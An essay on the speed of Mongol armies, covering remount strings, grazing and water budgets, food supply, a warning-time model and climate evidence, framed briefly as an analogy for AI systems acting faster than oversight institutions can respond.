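# The speed of Mongol armies: remounts, foraging, the yam relay, and the comparison with fast-acting AI systems

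## The Mongol campaigns and what it means to outpace an enemy

The Mongols were nomadic herders from the grasslands north of China who built the largest land empire in history in the thirteenth century. Chinggis (or Genghis) Khan united the tribes of what is now Mongolia in 1206. Biran and Kim (2024), in *The Rise of Chinggis Khan and the United Empire, 1206–1260*, treat the new state as the successor to the older Kereyit khanate. Chinggis and his descendants went on to rule two-thirds of Eurasia, according to *The Cambridge History of the Mongol Empire* (2023).

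The Mongols had a small population. The historian John Masson Smith, in *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, estimates that their army of 1211 had about 105,000 men, which was every able-bodied man, and that the whole people numbered roughly 700,000. The second figure is loose, since Smith takes the soldiers as one-fifth of the total, which would give 525,000. Popular histories often cite speed to explain how so few people conquered so much.

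Writers on AI risk are interested in cases like this because AI systems may come to act faster than the institutions overseeing them can notice, decide and respond. If mounted nomads could beat larger and richer states by outpacing them, software might do the same to a modern government. Whether the comparison helps depends on what the Mongols did faster than their enemies.

### The campaigns

Four groups of campaigns supply most of the evidence.

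- 1219–1223: Chinggis Khan invaded Khwarazm, an empire that covered much of Central Asia and Iran, and took Bukhara and Samarkand in early 1220. His generals Jebe and Sübe'etei pursued the fleeing shah, then led their force around the Caspian Sea and defeated an army of Rus' princes and Kipchak nomads on the river Kalka.
- 1236–1242: Chinggis's grandson Batu, with Sübe'etei as his most experienced general, conquered the peoples of the Volga, the Kipchaks and the Rus' principalities. Mongol forces entered Poland in February 1241 and Hungary in March, won battles two days apart at Liegnitz and Muhi, reached the Adriatic early in 1242 and withdrew that spring. Historians still disagree about why they left.
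- 1253–1260: The Great Khan Möngke sent his brother Hülegü against the remaining independent powers of Iran and Iraq. Hülegü broke the Nizari Ismailis, the "Assassins", in their mountain castles in late 1256, took Baghdad in early 1258 and invaded Syria in 1260. He then went back to Azerbaijan with most of his army, and the Mamluk rulers of Egypt destroyed the division he had left behind at ʿAyn Jalut on 3 September 1260.
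- 1299–1303: Ghazan, who ruled the state that Hülegü's family had founded in Iran, attacked Mamluk Syria three times. He won near Homs at the end of 1299 and held Damascus for a hundred days. Cold, wet weather cut short the second campaign, and the Mamluks beat the third army south of Damascus in April 1303.

The European dates come from Pow (2020), *Conquest and Withdrawal*, a dissertation on the invasions of Europe, and most of the dates for Iran and Syria come from Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Il-Khanids i. Dynastic History*. The dates are less certain than a list of them suggests. Encyclopaedia Iranica dates Möngke's dispatch of Hülegü to 1251. Smith (2007), in *Hülegü Moves West*, a study of the same march, puts the decision in 1253 and the departure in autumn 1254, after correcting a year given by a medieval historian.

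### A map in words

Two roads led west from Karakorum, the Mongol capital in central Mongolia. The southern one crossed the Altai mountains, passed Lake Zaysan in what is now eastern Kazakhstan and turned south to Almalyk in the Ili valley. Smith measures that stretch at about 1,675 miles (2,700 km). Samarkand was another 772 miles on. From there an army crossed the Oxus (now the Amu Darya) into Afghanistan and then Iran, where the main Assassin castles stood in the mountains south of the Caspian. Baghdad lay to the south-west, and Syria beyond the Euphrates. Smith puts Hülegü's whole route from Mongolia to Baghdad at 4,947 miles (almost 8,000 km). That figure is approximate, because the medieval writers name the main stopping places and Smith connected them using modern maps and guidebooks, with some guesswork about the routes.

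The northern road followed the steppe, the belt of grassland that runs across Kazakhstan. It reached the town of Bulghar on the Volga after about 3,000 miles, then passed north of the Black Sea and south of the Rus' towns. It ended beyond the Carpathians on the Hungarian Plain, the last big pasture in the west.

### The sources and their numbers

Five medieval writings carry much of the story, and each has its own trouble with figures.

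The *Secret History* is the Mongols' own account, written in Mongolian. World History Encyclopedia's *The Secret History of the Mongols* notes that it mainly covers tribal affairs and the conquest of China, so it is of limited use for the western campaigns. De Rachewiltz's translation, *The Secret History of the Mongols* (2015), calls it an "epic chronicle", which is a reason to read it with caution. Pow doubts a scene in which the Great Khan Ögedei berates his son Güyük for demoralizing the army, and suspects that the author wanted to deepen Güyük's disgrace after the fact. The lists of commanders are more useful. Smith's estimate of the size of the early army starts from the ninety-five leaders of "Thousands" it names.

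Juvaini was a Persian official who worked for the Mongols, joined Hülegü's expedition in November 1255 and later governed Baghdad. He began his history at Karakorum at twenty-seven and complained that he could write only for a few hours at night, when the caravan halted. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Jahāngošā-ye Jovayni* values him as a witness but notes that he relied heavily on oral reports and that some of his statements conflict. The sharpest criticism comes from Baku Research Institute's *Long Live Mongol Iranzamin*, which treats the book as state propaganda that exaggerated by millions the number of people killed for resisting the Mongols. That goes rather far, since Juvaini also wrote frankly about the evils of his time, but he wanted readers to see a divine punishment and so had little reason to undercount the dead.

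Rashid al-Din, Ghazan's vizier, compiled an official history between 1300 and 1310, probably with a team of assistants. He is indispensable because he could draw on the Mongols' own records through an envoy from the Mongol court in China, but he favored the branch of the dynasty that employed him. He also drew on Juvaini, as Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Jāmeʿ al-Tawāriḵ i. The Work* explains, so agreement between the two Persian historians may not be independent confirmation.

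The two Latin writers were closer to the events in Europe. The friar Carpini described his journey to Mongolia as the pope's envoy in 1245–1247 in *The Story of the Mongols Whom We Call the Tartars*. He reported that a woman of the court had poisoned Ögedei while the army was in Hungary, and that the army retreated as a result. Pow thinks this was probably rumor, and notes that Carpini relied heavily on Russian interpreters. Master Roger was a churchman whom the Mongols captured in Hungary. His letter, in Rady and Bak's edition, *Anonymus and Master Roger*, is an eyewitness account of 1241–1242, and Pow ranks it as the best text on the invasion. But Roger believed that Batu personally led the vanguard towards Pest, which the Asian sources contradict. People under attack often could not tell who commanded the army in front of them, let alone how large it was.

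Estimates of army size deserve particular suspicion. Counting tumens, divisions of nominally 10,000 men, can overstate an army's strength. Smith notes that Ghazan went to war in 1299 with eleven tumens at half strength, while the other halves guarded the frontiers, so multiplying by 10,000 would double his army. *Numbers in Mongol Warfare* (2012) disputes the common estimate of more than 50,000 men on each side at Muhi by comparing it with the armies richer kings could raise. In 1214 neither the king of France nor the German emperor could easily bring more than 10,000 men to one battlefield, of whom about 2,000 were horsemen. Edward I of England wanted 16,000 infantry for Scotland in 1300, raised 9,000 and was soon down to 6,000. The article concludes that the Mongol armies were much smaller than historians usually accept, though still larger in battle than their opponents'. The comparison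 bears more directly on the Hungarian army than on a nomad one in which every able-bodied man served. Still, if the article is right, the Mongols brought more men to the field than the defenders did, and speed explains less of their success.

Pow traced many familiar claims in modern books about the invasion of Europe back through the literature and found only other modern works that cite no sources.

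### Three different speeds

"The Mongols were fast" can mean at least three things, and popular accounts tend to run them together.

One is the march rate, the average distance an army covers per day over a whole march. It means little unless the writer says whether halts count. Hülegü's army made about 4 miles a day with its long halts and 5 to 6 without them. A march rate is also much lower than walking speed would suggest. Eight hours at three miles an hour should give 24 miles a day, but the military history blog ACOUP, in *New Acquisitions* (2019), puts a large body of infantry at 8 to 12. The army loses the other hours to breaking camp, waiting to set off, dealing with pack animals and wagons, and waiting for the last man to arrive. Cavalry has different limits, but a column of horsemen also has to wait for its rear.

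The second speed is that of a message. A rider who changes horses can keep up a pace that would ruin a single animal. Carpini and his companions went "as fast as the horses could trot" because they had fresh ones several times a day. An army of thousands could hardly find thousands of fresh horses waiting at each stop. Marco Polo's famous figure of 250 miles a day describes urgent couriers in Mongol-ruled China, not armies. It is also a poor guide to how fast news reached the defenders, because the relay post served the Mongols. A threatened king had to rely on merchants, refugees and his own riders.

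The third is response time, which is how long a defender needs after receiving the message to decide, assemble forces and act. A kingdom without a large standing army had to summon men from their homes, wait for them to arm and travel, and feed those who came first while the rest were still on the road.

The Mongols also needed time to gather their forces. Möngke sent Hülegü home to prepare in February 1253, on Smith's dating, and the army left roughly twenty months later, in the autumn of 1254. But an attacker can gather its forces before the defender knows of the threat, which gives it a head start even if both sides muster at the same pace.

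Tempo, a related term, is the rate at which one side completes decision cycles relative to its opponent once fighting has begun. A decision cycle is the repeated sequence of observing, judging, deciding and acting, and the best-known version is the American pilot John Boyd's "OODA loop". If one side can change its plan every two days and the other every six, the first has three times the tempo, even if both armies march at the same rate.

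### Warning time

A simple model connects the three speeds. Warning time is the time between the defender's learning of an attack and the attacker's arrival. If the news and the army set out together over the same distance, then:

warning time = distance ÷ army speed − distance ÷ news speed

A defender is too late when response time exceeds warning time. Army speed here means the average rate of march, including halts, because a defender can use the days when the enemy rests.

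In an invented example, an army marches on a city 1,000 km away at 25 km a day, so it arrives in 40 days. News of the march travels at 150 km a day and reaches the city in about 7, which gives the ruler about 33 days of warning. If mustering the city's troops takes 45 days, they will be ready about 12 days after the army arrives.

The ruler in this example loses the race even though nothing moves especially quickly and the news arrives more than a month before the army. Armies seldom outrun news of themselves, since a few riders can nearly always move faster than a column. It is much easier for an army to arrive before the defender has finished mustering troops.

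The army's pace matters much more than the speed of the ruler's messengers. Doubling the speed of the news to 300 km a day gains him a little over three days. Even if the news arrived instantly, he would have only 40 days' warning, and the muster takes 45. With the news at its original speed, an army moving 50 km a day would cut the warning to about 13 days, while one moving 19 km a day would leave just enough time for the muster. A faster muster would also work. If the ruler could assemble his men in 30 days, they would be ready before an army moving at the original pace arrived.

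The time defenders have also depends on distance. Once the same army is inside the country and only 100 km from the next town, the townspeople have little more than three days before it arrives. A kingdom that misses its first chance to assemble its forces may therefore find each later attempt harder.

Some of the factors the model leaves out favored the Mongols. It assumes that news leaves when the army does, but an attacker can delay the news by keeping its plans secret. According to Carpini, a Mongol who revealed such plans, especially before a war, received a hundred heavy strokes on the back. Such discipline could lengthen the Mongols' lead even if their army moved no faster.

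The model also assumes that the defender understands the news. A French chronicler, Alberic of Trois-Fontaines, recorded that word of the campaign of 1222–1224 against the Kipchaks and Rus' had reached France in the year of the events. The same chronicle calls Chinggis Khan "King David". Pow rightly uses the entry to refute the idea that Latin Europe knew nothing of the Mongols before they attacked it. But people who took the invader for a King David had hardly received a warning they could act on. The model's clock should start when a ruler recognizes a threat to himself, which may be long after the first report.

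In other campaigns the defender had ample time by the model's standard. Hülegü took more than three years to reach Baghdad. He sent envoys ahead to reserve pasture and strengthen bridges, and ordered rulers from Anatolia to eastern Iran to supply men and provisions, so his approach can't have been a secret. The Mongols had also attacked Baghdad in the 1230s and again around 1242, and the city had driven them off both times. Three years was long enough for almost any muster, so a lack of warning can't explain why Baghdad fell.

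## How a string of remounts carries one rider

A Mongol army's speed and endurance depended on horses that were too small for their riders. A soldier therefore took a remount string, spare horses that he led and rode in turn. He usually had three to five horses, counting the one he was riding. These remounts let armies keep moving for months, but they also limited what the men could wear and how they could fight.

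### The pony and its load

Smith takes his measurements from the modern Mongolian pony, which weighs about 600 lb and stands roughly 50 inches at the withers, the high point of the back. For the load he uses a limit of 17% of body weight, from Donald Engels's study of how Alexander the Great supplied his army:

0.17 × 600 lb = 102 lb

Most grown men, even unarmed, weigh more than a Mongol pony should carry. Smith (1998), in *Nomads on Ponies vs. Slaves on Horses*, a review in the *Journal of the American Oriental Society*, estimates that the rider weighed perhaps 50% more than the pony should carry. That makes him about 150 lb, or a quarter of the pony's weight.

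If the true limit were 25% rather than Smith's 17%, a 150 lb man would not overload the horse. But the evidence that Mongols rotated their horses doesn't depend on Smith's figure, because Carpini described the practice. In the text reproduced by the medieval history site De Re Militari, he says the Mongols did not ride a horse again "for three or four days after" using it. He was warning European commanders against long pursuits, since they had fewer horses and would tire them out.

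### How many horses per man

If a horse works for one day and rests for three, a rider needs four horses to have one ready every morning. If it rests for four days, he needs five.

Smith settles on five mounts per soldier. His best evidence comes from Ghazan's Syrian campaign of 1299, for which each soldier had orders to bring five mounts. He also cites the Persian historian Vassaf, who reports an army of 65,000 men with 325,000 ponies. The number of ponies is exactly five times the number of men, so it may be a calculation rather than a count of the animals that turned up.

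Others give lower figures. Rossabi (1994), in *All the Khan's Horses*, puts the number at three or four horses per cavalryman. The Crimean Tatars, who descended from the Mongols of the western steppe, took three, according to a modern study that Smith cites. The same study mentions Tatars who changed horses five times a day and a force that covered 20 miles a day, and Smith takes both as signs of five horses per man. But five changes a day don't require five horses, since a man with three can ride the same horse more than once. Changing horses during the day also differs from the method Carpini described, in which a horse worked for a day and then rested for several. The number of horses probably varied with the campaign and with what each man owned.

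### A day on the march

Smith works out the marching day in *Hülegü Moves West*, first published in 2006 in Linda Komaroff's collection *Beyond the Legacy of Genghis Khan*. The ponies walked 16 miles in about four hours, at 4 mph. They needed about eight hours to graze, and Smith allows another eight for sleep. He does not assign the remaining four hours, which the usual delays of a large column could easily have filled.

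With three ponies per man, Smith suggests, the day's march might fall to around nine miles. He offers this as one possible reason for Hülegü's slow progress, and he has no direct evidence that Hülegü's men took only three. Nor does he show how he got the nine miles, but it is close to what comes out if every pony carries the rider the same average distance. With five ponies and a 16-mile march, each pony carries him 3.2 miles a day on average. Holding that constant gives the following:

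| Ponies per man | Each pony carries the rider | Day's march | Walking time at 4 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | every day | 3.2 miles | under 1 hour |
| 3 | one day in three | 9.6 miles | 2.4 hours |
| 5 | one day in five | 16 miles | 4 hours |
| 10 | one day in ten | 32 miles | 8 hours |

The rule is crude and fails at both ends of the table. A man with a single pony could surely ride more than three miles a day. Ten ponies would allow 32 miles, but eight hours each of walking, grazing and sleep would leave no time to make camp. Up to about five, each added pony reduces how long the others must carry the rider. Beyond that, the army is short of time rather than ponies, and each extra pony needs more grass.

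A bigger string of remounts added endurance but did little for top speed, because the spare ponies had to walk every mile too, though without a rider, and the whole string moved at the pace of a walking pony. A relay rider like Carpini changed to rested horses, but a soldier's spares had already walked as far that day as he had. The string let him cover another 16 miles the next day and the day after that, when a man with one overloaded pony would have had to stop and let it recover.

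A small party in a hurry could presumably go faster for a few days by trotting, changing horses often and giving them less time to graze. The ponies would lose condition and then need rest.

Chinggis Khan tried to stop his men from wasting their horses in this way. Smith quotes him telling soldiers to keep in mind how far they had to go and to spare their mounts. According to the *Secret History*, he also had them march without bridles or cruppers (straps that help hold the saddle in place), which made it hard to gallop. The order suggests that the men galloped when nobody stopped them, and that using a string of remounts well took discipline.

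### Geldings or mares

Historians disagree about which horses the soldiers rode. Smith says "always geldings", because castrated males are easier to handle and do not call out when they meet mares or stallions. He adds that Mongols believe they should not ride a mare for four months after she conceives, which is usually in June or July. Rossabi says cavalrymen usually preferred mares, because their milk would help feed the men on long campaigns.

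Neither case is strong. Smith's evidence on breeding comes from a twentieth-century study of Mongol society, and the four months would be over by October or November, when a winter campaign might be starting. Rossabi was writing for a magazine and cites no source for the preference. Some support for geldings comes from Egypt. Reuven Amitai's *The Mamluk's Best Friend*, a chapter on the horses of the Mamluks, the slave-soldiers who ruled Egypt, reports that Mamluk writers always used *ikdish*, the Turkish word for a gelding, for horses connected with the Mongols or with the Turks of Anatolia. By then, however, the word may simply have meant a type of horse. An army could also have ridden geldings and brought some mares along for milk, in which case both historians would be partly right.

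### Fresh horses in battle

Spare horses also helped in battle. Rossabi describes how the force under Jebe and Sübe'etei, on its way around the Caspian, pretended to flee from Georgian cavalry. Once the Georgians' horses were exhausted, the Mongols rode to their reserve horses, changed mounts and charged.

Smith thinks the riders also needed to change horses during battles. In his reconstruction, a line of archers gallops at about 20 mph, each man shoots one arrow, and the line wheels away to the rear, having covered some 480 yards in less than a minute. Four lines take turns. After three or four charges each, which take about fifteen minutes altogether, the ponies need rest or replacement. Smith compares this with polo, in which a player needs at least two horses, and preferably six, to get through six periods of about seven minutes. The archers also had to go back for arrows, because the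 quiver held only about six, and Smith has each man refilling it from a larger store when he fetched a new mount.

Amitai, writing earlier as Amitai-Preiss, is less sure. In *Mamluks and Mongols*, the closing chapter of his 1995 book on the wars in Syria, he finds a change of horses in mid-battle hard to picture. The men would have had to find their own mounts in the confusion, and it isn't clear who would have been holding them. Smith's one example of where the reserve stood is Mount Naqu, where Chinggis put it behind his two fighting units in a battle against the Naimans, a rival steppe people. But Smith calls the mention unusual, "perhaps unique", and concedes that the spare ponies would seem to be out of reach in a large formation, with ten units of a thousand lined up one behind another. A change before the charge, at a place chosen in advance, is much easier to believe.

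### What the small horse cost

A pony that was already overloaded could hardly carry armor as well. By Smith's estimate, a man with armor and extra weapons would have weighed about 204 lb, twice what the pony should carry. Most Mongols therefore went without armor, which they also could not easily afford, and fought with bows, axes and clubs. But Smith allows for some armored units behind the light cavalry, and Rossabi describes heavy cavalry in helmets and mail at the battle of the Kalka.

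The difference mattered most against the Mamluks, who fed their horses on fodder because Egypt had too little pasture. Smith infers from the exercises these horses performed under armored riders that they weighed around 1,000 lb. At 17% of its body weight, a horse of that size should carry 170 lb. The same 204 lb man would exceed that limit by a fifth, but he would be double the limit for a pony. Smith concludes that the Mongols could not hope to win hand-to-hand, because the bigger horses would knock them and their ponies over. The Mongols could instead stay out of reach, wear out the Mamluks' horses and shoot as they rode away. The Mamluks charged when the ponies tired and the Mongols ran out of arrows.

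Smith first made this comparison in 1984, in an article on ʿAyn Jalut in the *Harvard Journal of Asiatic Studies*. Amitai-Preiss accepts much of it but thinks the two armies were more evenly matched. Several medieval writers describe the Mongols as better armed than Smith does: Thomas of Spalato mentions helmets and swords, and Marco Polo mentions swords, maces and shields. By the 1260s the Mongols also ruled Iran, whose armorers could have equipped them better and whose grain could have strengthened their horses. They also seized horses from Bedouin and Armenians. Not all Mamluks were elite troops. Their sultan at ʿAyn Jalut had held power for less than a year, too short a time to build a large corps of his own.

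Baybars, the Mamluk sultan who beat a Mongol force in Anatolia in 1277, also provides good evidence for his view. An official on the campaign recorded that Baybars refused to have the drums beaten in celebration. Baybars said he had once believed that 10,000 of his horsemen could defeat 30,000 Mongols, but he had just met 7,000 with his whole army and nearly lost. Amitai-Preiss suspects that the Mongol force was larger than 7,000, but a commander who thought his men and horses were far superior would hardly have talked this way.

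Smith answered in 1998 that the Mongols in Iran had some 150,000 men to mount, far more than captured horses could supply. He added that they could not breed large horses on grass, because a big animal takes too long to graze its fill. He took the 1299 order to bring five mounts as proof that they still rode ponies. He also cited Rashid al-Din, who wrote that the government's supply of arms was inadequate until Ghazan reformed it. But Rashid al-Din was Ghazan's vizier and had good reason to make the years before the reform look bad.

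Smith has the better case on the horses, since Amitai-Preiss himself says there is no explicit evidence that the Mongols adopted larger breeds. Their positions on weapons are closer than they look, because a sword or a mace adds only a few pounds to the load. Even if the Mongols carried more of these weapons, full armor could still have made the riders too heavy for their ponies.

Smith probably overstates the contrast in spare horses. He says the Mamluks had far fewer than the Mongols, and that many had none, but their officers brought reserves, and Amitai cites an expedition of 1261 for which Baybars gave each of a hundred Mamluks three horses and a camel. The same chapter quotes a Latin writer of 1291 who thought Mamluk horses smaller than European ones, so they may have been large only compared with ponies. Heavier horses also did not always win, since in the Mongol victory of 1299, by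 Smith's own account, the Mongols dismounted, sheltered behind their ponies and shot down the Mamluks' unarmored horses as they charged.

Some Mongols later got bigger horses, but they had to give up nomadic life to feed them. When Chinggis's grandson Qubilai wanted armored cavalry for his war in southern China, he assigned each Mongol soldier 75 acres of farmland, according to Smith. Chinese families worked the land and grew enough fodder for a few warhorses and brood mares. The plot was too small to pasture the hundred sheep that a nomad family needed, so these soldiers gave up their flocks.

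## Feeding men and horses from the land

A string of remounts was useful only if the army could feed it. Mongol ponies could live on steppe grass alone, which larger horses can't do. In 1241 the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II told the king of England that the ponies reportedly ate bark, leaves and roots when they had no fodder. Smith, who cites the letter, adds that they ate snow when streams froze in winter. A Mongol army therefore did not have to haul feed for its horses, but it had to find fresh grass every day, and the supply limited how long it could stay in one place.

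### The forage budget

A simple formula gives the area that an army's animals strip in a day:

land grazed per day = number of ponies × daily intake ÷ yield per acre

Smith allowed each pony 9.33 lb of grass a day in dry weight, and took 534 lb per acre as a year's growth on good Inner Asian pasture. A full tumen had 10,000 men with five ponies each:

50,000 × 9.33 lb = 466,500 lb of grass a day

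466,500 lb ÷ 534 lb per acre = about 874 acres, or 1.4 square miles

Because 534 lb is the growth of a whole year, the ponies can graze each acre only once. An army on the march reaches new grass every evening. One that halts has to send its animals farther out each day. The table assumes even pasture on all sides of the camp:

| Length of stay | One tumen strips | Distance from camp to fresh grass | Five tumens strip | Distance from camp to fresh grass |
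|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 sq. miles | 0.7 miles | 7 sq. miles | 1.5 miles |
| 10 days | 14 sq. miles | 2 miles | 68 sq. miles | 5 miles |
| 30 days | 41 sq. miles | 3.6 miles | 205 sq. miles | 8 miles |
| 90 days | 123 sq. miles | 6 miles | 614 sq. miles | 14 miles |

After a month with five tumens in one camp, a pony that went out to fresh grass and came back at night would walk 16 miles, as far as on a day's march. The real areas were probably larger, because ponies trample grass and leave some of it, and in early spring most of the year's grass has not yet grown. If ponies ate only half of what grew, every area in the table would double. But many tumens were under strength, and some armies may have brought fewer than five ponies per man, which would reduce the area they needed.

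The ponies also needed water every day. Smith gives a minimum of five US gallons each, or 250,000 gallons for a tumen. A stream carrying three gallons a second would supply that much, but in dry country the ponies could graze only within reach of such a stream.

A commander therefore had to move on or win quickly unless he spread his men out. In the summer of 1256 Hülegü's army spent a month at Ustuva in north-eastern Iran and left when, in Juvaini's words, "mountain and plain had been denuded of grass". By the table, the five tumens that Smith counts in the army soon afterwards would have stripped about 200 square miles, so Juvaini was probably not exaggerating much. In November, at the Assassin castle of Maymun Diz, some generals wanted to postpone the siege because the horses were thin and fodder would have to come from as far away as Armenia and Kirman, in south-eastern Iran. Hülegü attacked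 anyway, and the castle surrendered twelve days after he arrived.

Nomads had long experience of spreading out. Ong Khan, a twelfth-century ruler of the Kereyit, split his people into three groups for their seasonal moves even in peacetime, according to a *Military History Quarterly* article republished by HistoryNet. Batu's court later got its milk from thirty camps of a hundred mares each, all a day's journey away.

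### Why the families and flocks stayed behind

Sheep would have made the shortage of grass much worse. A nomad family needed about a hundred. Iranian nomads told the anthropologist Fredrik Barth in the twentieth century that a family could not live on fewer than sixty. Smith counts five sheep as one pony, so the million sheep belonging to a tumen's 10,000 families would eat as much as 200,000 ponies. The sheep and the 50,000 war ponies together would strip 6.8 square miles a day, compared with 1.4 for the war ponies alone.

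Sheep would also have slowed the march. Smith puts their pace at 2 to 3 miles a day in his study of Hülegü, and in *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* he gives 4 miles for sheep, 10 for cattle and 15 for ponies. The lower figure for sheep describes whole migrations, which may include days of rest. Even at 4 miles a day, a flock would need almost four days to cover what the ponies covered in one.

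In most major wars the Mongols therefore left their families, flocks and baggage in a camp called the a'uruq, which had its own pastures, administrators and guards. Hülegü left one in Mongolia with Möngke and another at Almalyk, and more stayed behind in western Iran as he approached Baghdad.

In HistoryNet's account, by contrast, the full a'uruq traveled with Hülegü on the long march west. Smith's version fits the pace better, since the army covered 5 to 6 miles a day between halts, about twice as fast as a migration with sheep. But the army was not completely separated from the a'uruq. Two of Hülegü's wives traveled with him most of the way, and the thousand "families" of Chinese siege specialists may have been whole households riding in wagons.

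Men who left the a'uruq could be separated from their families for years. Hülegü sent for his other two wives in 1263, but he had died by the time they reached Iran in 1268. Smith thinks many of the soldiers recruited in Central Asia never saw their families again, because Möngke intended the army to stay in Iran permanently.

### What the men ate

The army had also left most of its food behind with the sheep. By weight, the men needed much less food than the ponies. HistoryNet uses a pound of bread and a pound of meat a day as a rough standard for European armies. At that rate, 10,000 men would need 20,000 lb a day, about 4% of what a tumen's ponies ate. But men can't eat grass, so their food had to come from animals or from farmers.

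At home the Mongols drank a great deal of milk. Harvard Magazine (2020) reports that modern herders get 30 to 50% of their summer calories from dairy foods, and that men may drink eight liters a day of *airag*, fermented mare's milk. But Smith (2000), in *Dietary Decadence and Dynastic Decline in the Mongol Empire*, says most of the herd gave milk for only about five months a year, and mares for three to five. Mare's milk is also so thin that a man who lived on nothing else would have needed nine pints a day for 2,000 calories, which was all that two mares could spare from their foals.

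HistoryNet gives a much higher estimate of how much food milk could provide. It estimates that five horses, most of them mares, and one sheep could give a soldier 120 days of meat and 280 days of airag. His daily ration would be half a pound of mutton and two quarts of airag, which HistoryNet puts at 3,300 calories or more. That total is far too high because it relies on a figure of 280 calories per cup, which would make mare's milk richer than sheep's milk. With Smith's values for both foods, the same ration comes to about 1,800 calories.

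The soldier would also have had to store most of the milk, since HistoryNet dates the foaling season from mid-June to early October. Two quarts weigh about 4 lb, so a pony's load of 100 lb would last only 25 days. If the soldiers rode geldings, as Smith believes, their mounts gave no milk.

Dried milk made a better ration. Harvard Magazine describes light, energy-rich curds that keep for up to two years, and Smith says the Mongols dried skimmed cow's milk for the months when the animals gave none. A soldier leaving in autumn could take food his family had made in summer.

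The ponies themselves were the main reserve of meat. According to Smith, a 600-lb pony yields 240 lb of meat, enough to feed 200 men for a day. A tumen with nothing else to eat would have to kill 50 ponies a day. After a hundred days it would have eaten a tenth of its mounts, a serious loss but slow enough for an army to survive a period without other food. Smith estimates that if each man brought one extra pony to eat, the force could live on horsemeat for about seven months. The extra ponies would need no transport, but at the start they would need another 175 acres of grass a day. Horses captured on the way could also be eaten, and Smith suspects that most were. The ponies' dung could also be used as fuel, since it burns well once dry.

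Figures for mutton per man vary a hundredfold. HistoryNet cites evidence from the historian David Morgan that a full campaign season might take thirty sheep per soldier. It also cites a source that gives three dried sheep for every ten men for the whole Khwarazm campaign. At 60 lb of meat per sheep and the 1.2 lb a day implied by Smith's figures, thirty sheep would feed a man for about four years, and his share of the dried sheep for about two weeks. The thirty sheep make more sense as a herd for milking and breeding, and the dried mutton as an emergency ration.

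A rider in need could open a vein in his horse and drink the blood. Marco Polo claimed that men could ride for ten days this way without cooking a meal or lighting a fire. Even if he was right, horses working hard can't keep giving blood for long, so this would have suited a small party in a hurry better than an army.

### Supplies waiting ahead

In 1299 Ghazan's men set out with six months' rations. Even one pound a day comes to about 180 lb per man, nearly two full pony loads, so a great many animals must have been carrying or providing food. Cambridge University Press (2009), on its blog, gives the popular view that the Mongols had no cumbersome supply train and "lived off the horse". That may be close to the truth for a fast column on good grass for some weeks, but it does not hold for the big campaigns.

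The Mongols arranged supplies along Hülegü's route in advance. His envoys reserved pasture from Karakorum to the Oxus, and according to HistoryNet, Mongol garrisons had to leave their usual grazing to make room. The lands on the way had to provide a skin of wine and a *taghar* (a dry measure) of flour for every man. When the army stopped at Radkan in north-eastern Iran, wine and fodder came from Merv and other districts beyond the mountains. At Maymun Diz, officials prepared to requisition flour, fodder and animals from all over northern Iran. The campaign depended on officials who could give orders to farmers a thousand miles ahead of the army, and Smith concludes that it was not a self-sufficient nomad campaign.

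Before invading Hungary, the Mongols saved pasture with less effort, by leaving it ungrazed. Master Roger wrote that in 1240, after driving the Kipchaks over the Carpathians, they withdrew four or five days' journey and left the borderlands untouched so that they would have food and fodder there when they returned and no news of them would reach the Hungarians. Roger may have been guessing at their motives, or he may have heard about them as a prisoner. Unlike Hülegü's reserved meadows, grass saved this way gave the defenders no warning.

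Horses fattened on this grass probably did not give the soldiers milk for the first days of fighting, although HistoryNet suggests they did. The Mongols entered Hungary in March, and by HistoryNet's own dates, mares begin to give milk about three months later. The horses needed the grass for themselves after a winter on the steppe.

Once they held northern China, the Mongols also had food sent to their homeland. From about 1234, Ögedei ordered that five hundred wagons of food and drink arrive in Karakorum from the Chinese provinces every day, each drawn by six oxen. Smith estimates the total at 1,000 tons a day, enough to give most people in Mongolia two pounds of food and a pint of drink. He had to guess how much each wagon carried, and the order doesn't prove that all the wagons arrived.

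### Campaigning in winter

The Mongols often fought in winter, partly because the ponies were fat by then. Hülegü's animals spent the summer of 1255 on mountain pastures near Almalyk before moving on. Smith explains that snow on the dry steppe is usually thin enough for ponies to dig through to the grass, and that cold weather helped in Russia by freezing the rivers an army had to cross. In the Middle East, winter rain brought more water and better pasture, and the horses avoided the dangerous summer heat. The men kept warm partly by traveling in close formation, with several ponies each.

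But food was scarcer in winter. The mares and ewes gave no milk, and on the steppe the ponies lived on old grass and their own fat, neither of which the army could replace until spring. Deep or heavy snow could also halt an army. In January 1256 blizzards and hailstorms caught Hülegü near Shiburghan, in what is now northern Afghanistan, and he had to spend the rest of the winter there.

### Rain and the growth of the herds

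In the forage formula, a tenth more grass per acre feeds a tenth more animals. A run of wet years in Mongolia could therefore have helped build the herds behind the conquests, and there is good evidence that one occurred. Pederson, Hessl and colleagues measured the growth rings of 107 living and dead pines on a lava flow in central Mongolia (*Pluvials, droughts, the Mongol Empire, and modern Mongolia*, 2014). The trees have so little soil that dry years stunt them, which makes their rings a useful record of moisture.

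The tree rings cover 1,112 years and account for 56% of the variation in the region's modern water balance. Every year from 1211 to 1225 was wetter than average. No other wet period in the record matches this one, although some single years and the twentieth century as a whole were wetter. A severe drought had struck in the 1180s, during the tribal wars of Chinggis Khan's youth, and another began in 1226 and lasted four years.

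Ring widths also match satellite measurements of how green the modern steppe is, so Pederson and colleagues have good grounds for thinking that grass grew well in the wet years. They infer that more grass meant more horses and a stronger state, but nobody has counts of the herds. Nicola Di Cosmo, the historian on the team, said in Scientific American's *Rise of Genghis Khan Linked to Unusual Rains in Mongolia* that they had still to prove that a larger political establishment needs land of a certain productivity.

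The rain also came too late to explain how the Mongols got their first horses. Chinggis united the tribes in 1206, five years before the wet period began. The army of about 105,000 men that Smith describes already existed in 1211, and a foal born that year would have been too young for war for several years. The rain could still have helped the Mongols replace losses and mount the invasion of Khwarazm in 1219.

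A later paper, *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households*, reports that in a model of herding families, large, stable networks were more likely to form when pasture was productive. That makes the proposed link plausible but does not test it against the events themselves. Struck, Bliedtner and colleagues (2022), in *Central Mongolian lake sediments reveal new insights on climate change*, found that the area around Lake Telmen was generally dry from 700 to 1300 and became more humid only afterwards. But their two methods of dating the sediment differ by up to 246 years, so the core can't confirm or rule out a fifteen-year wet spell.

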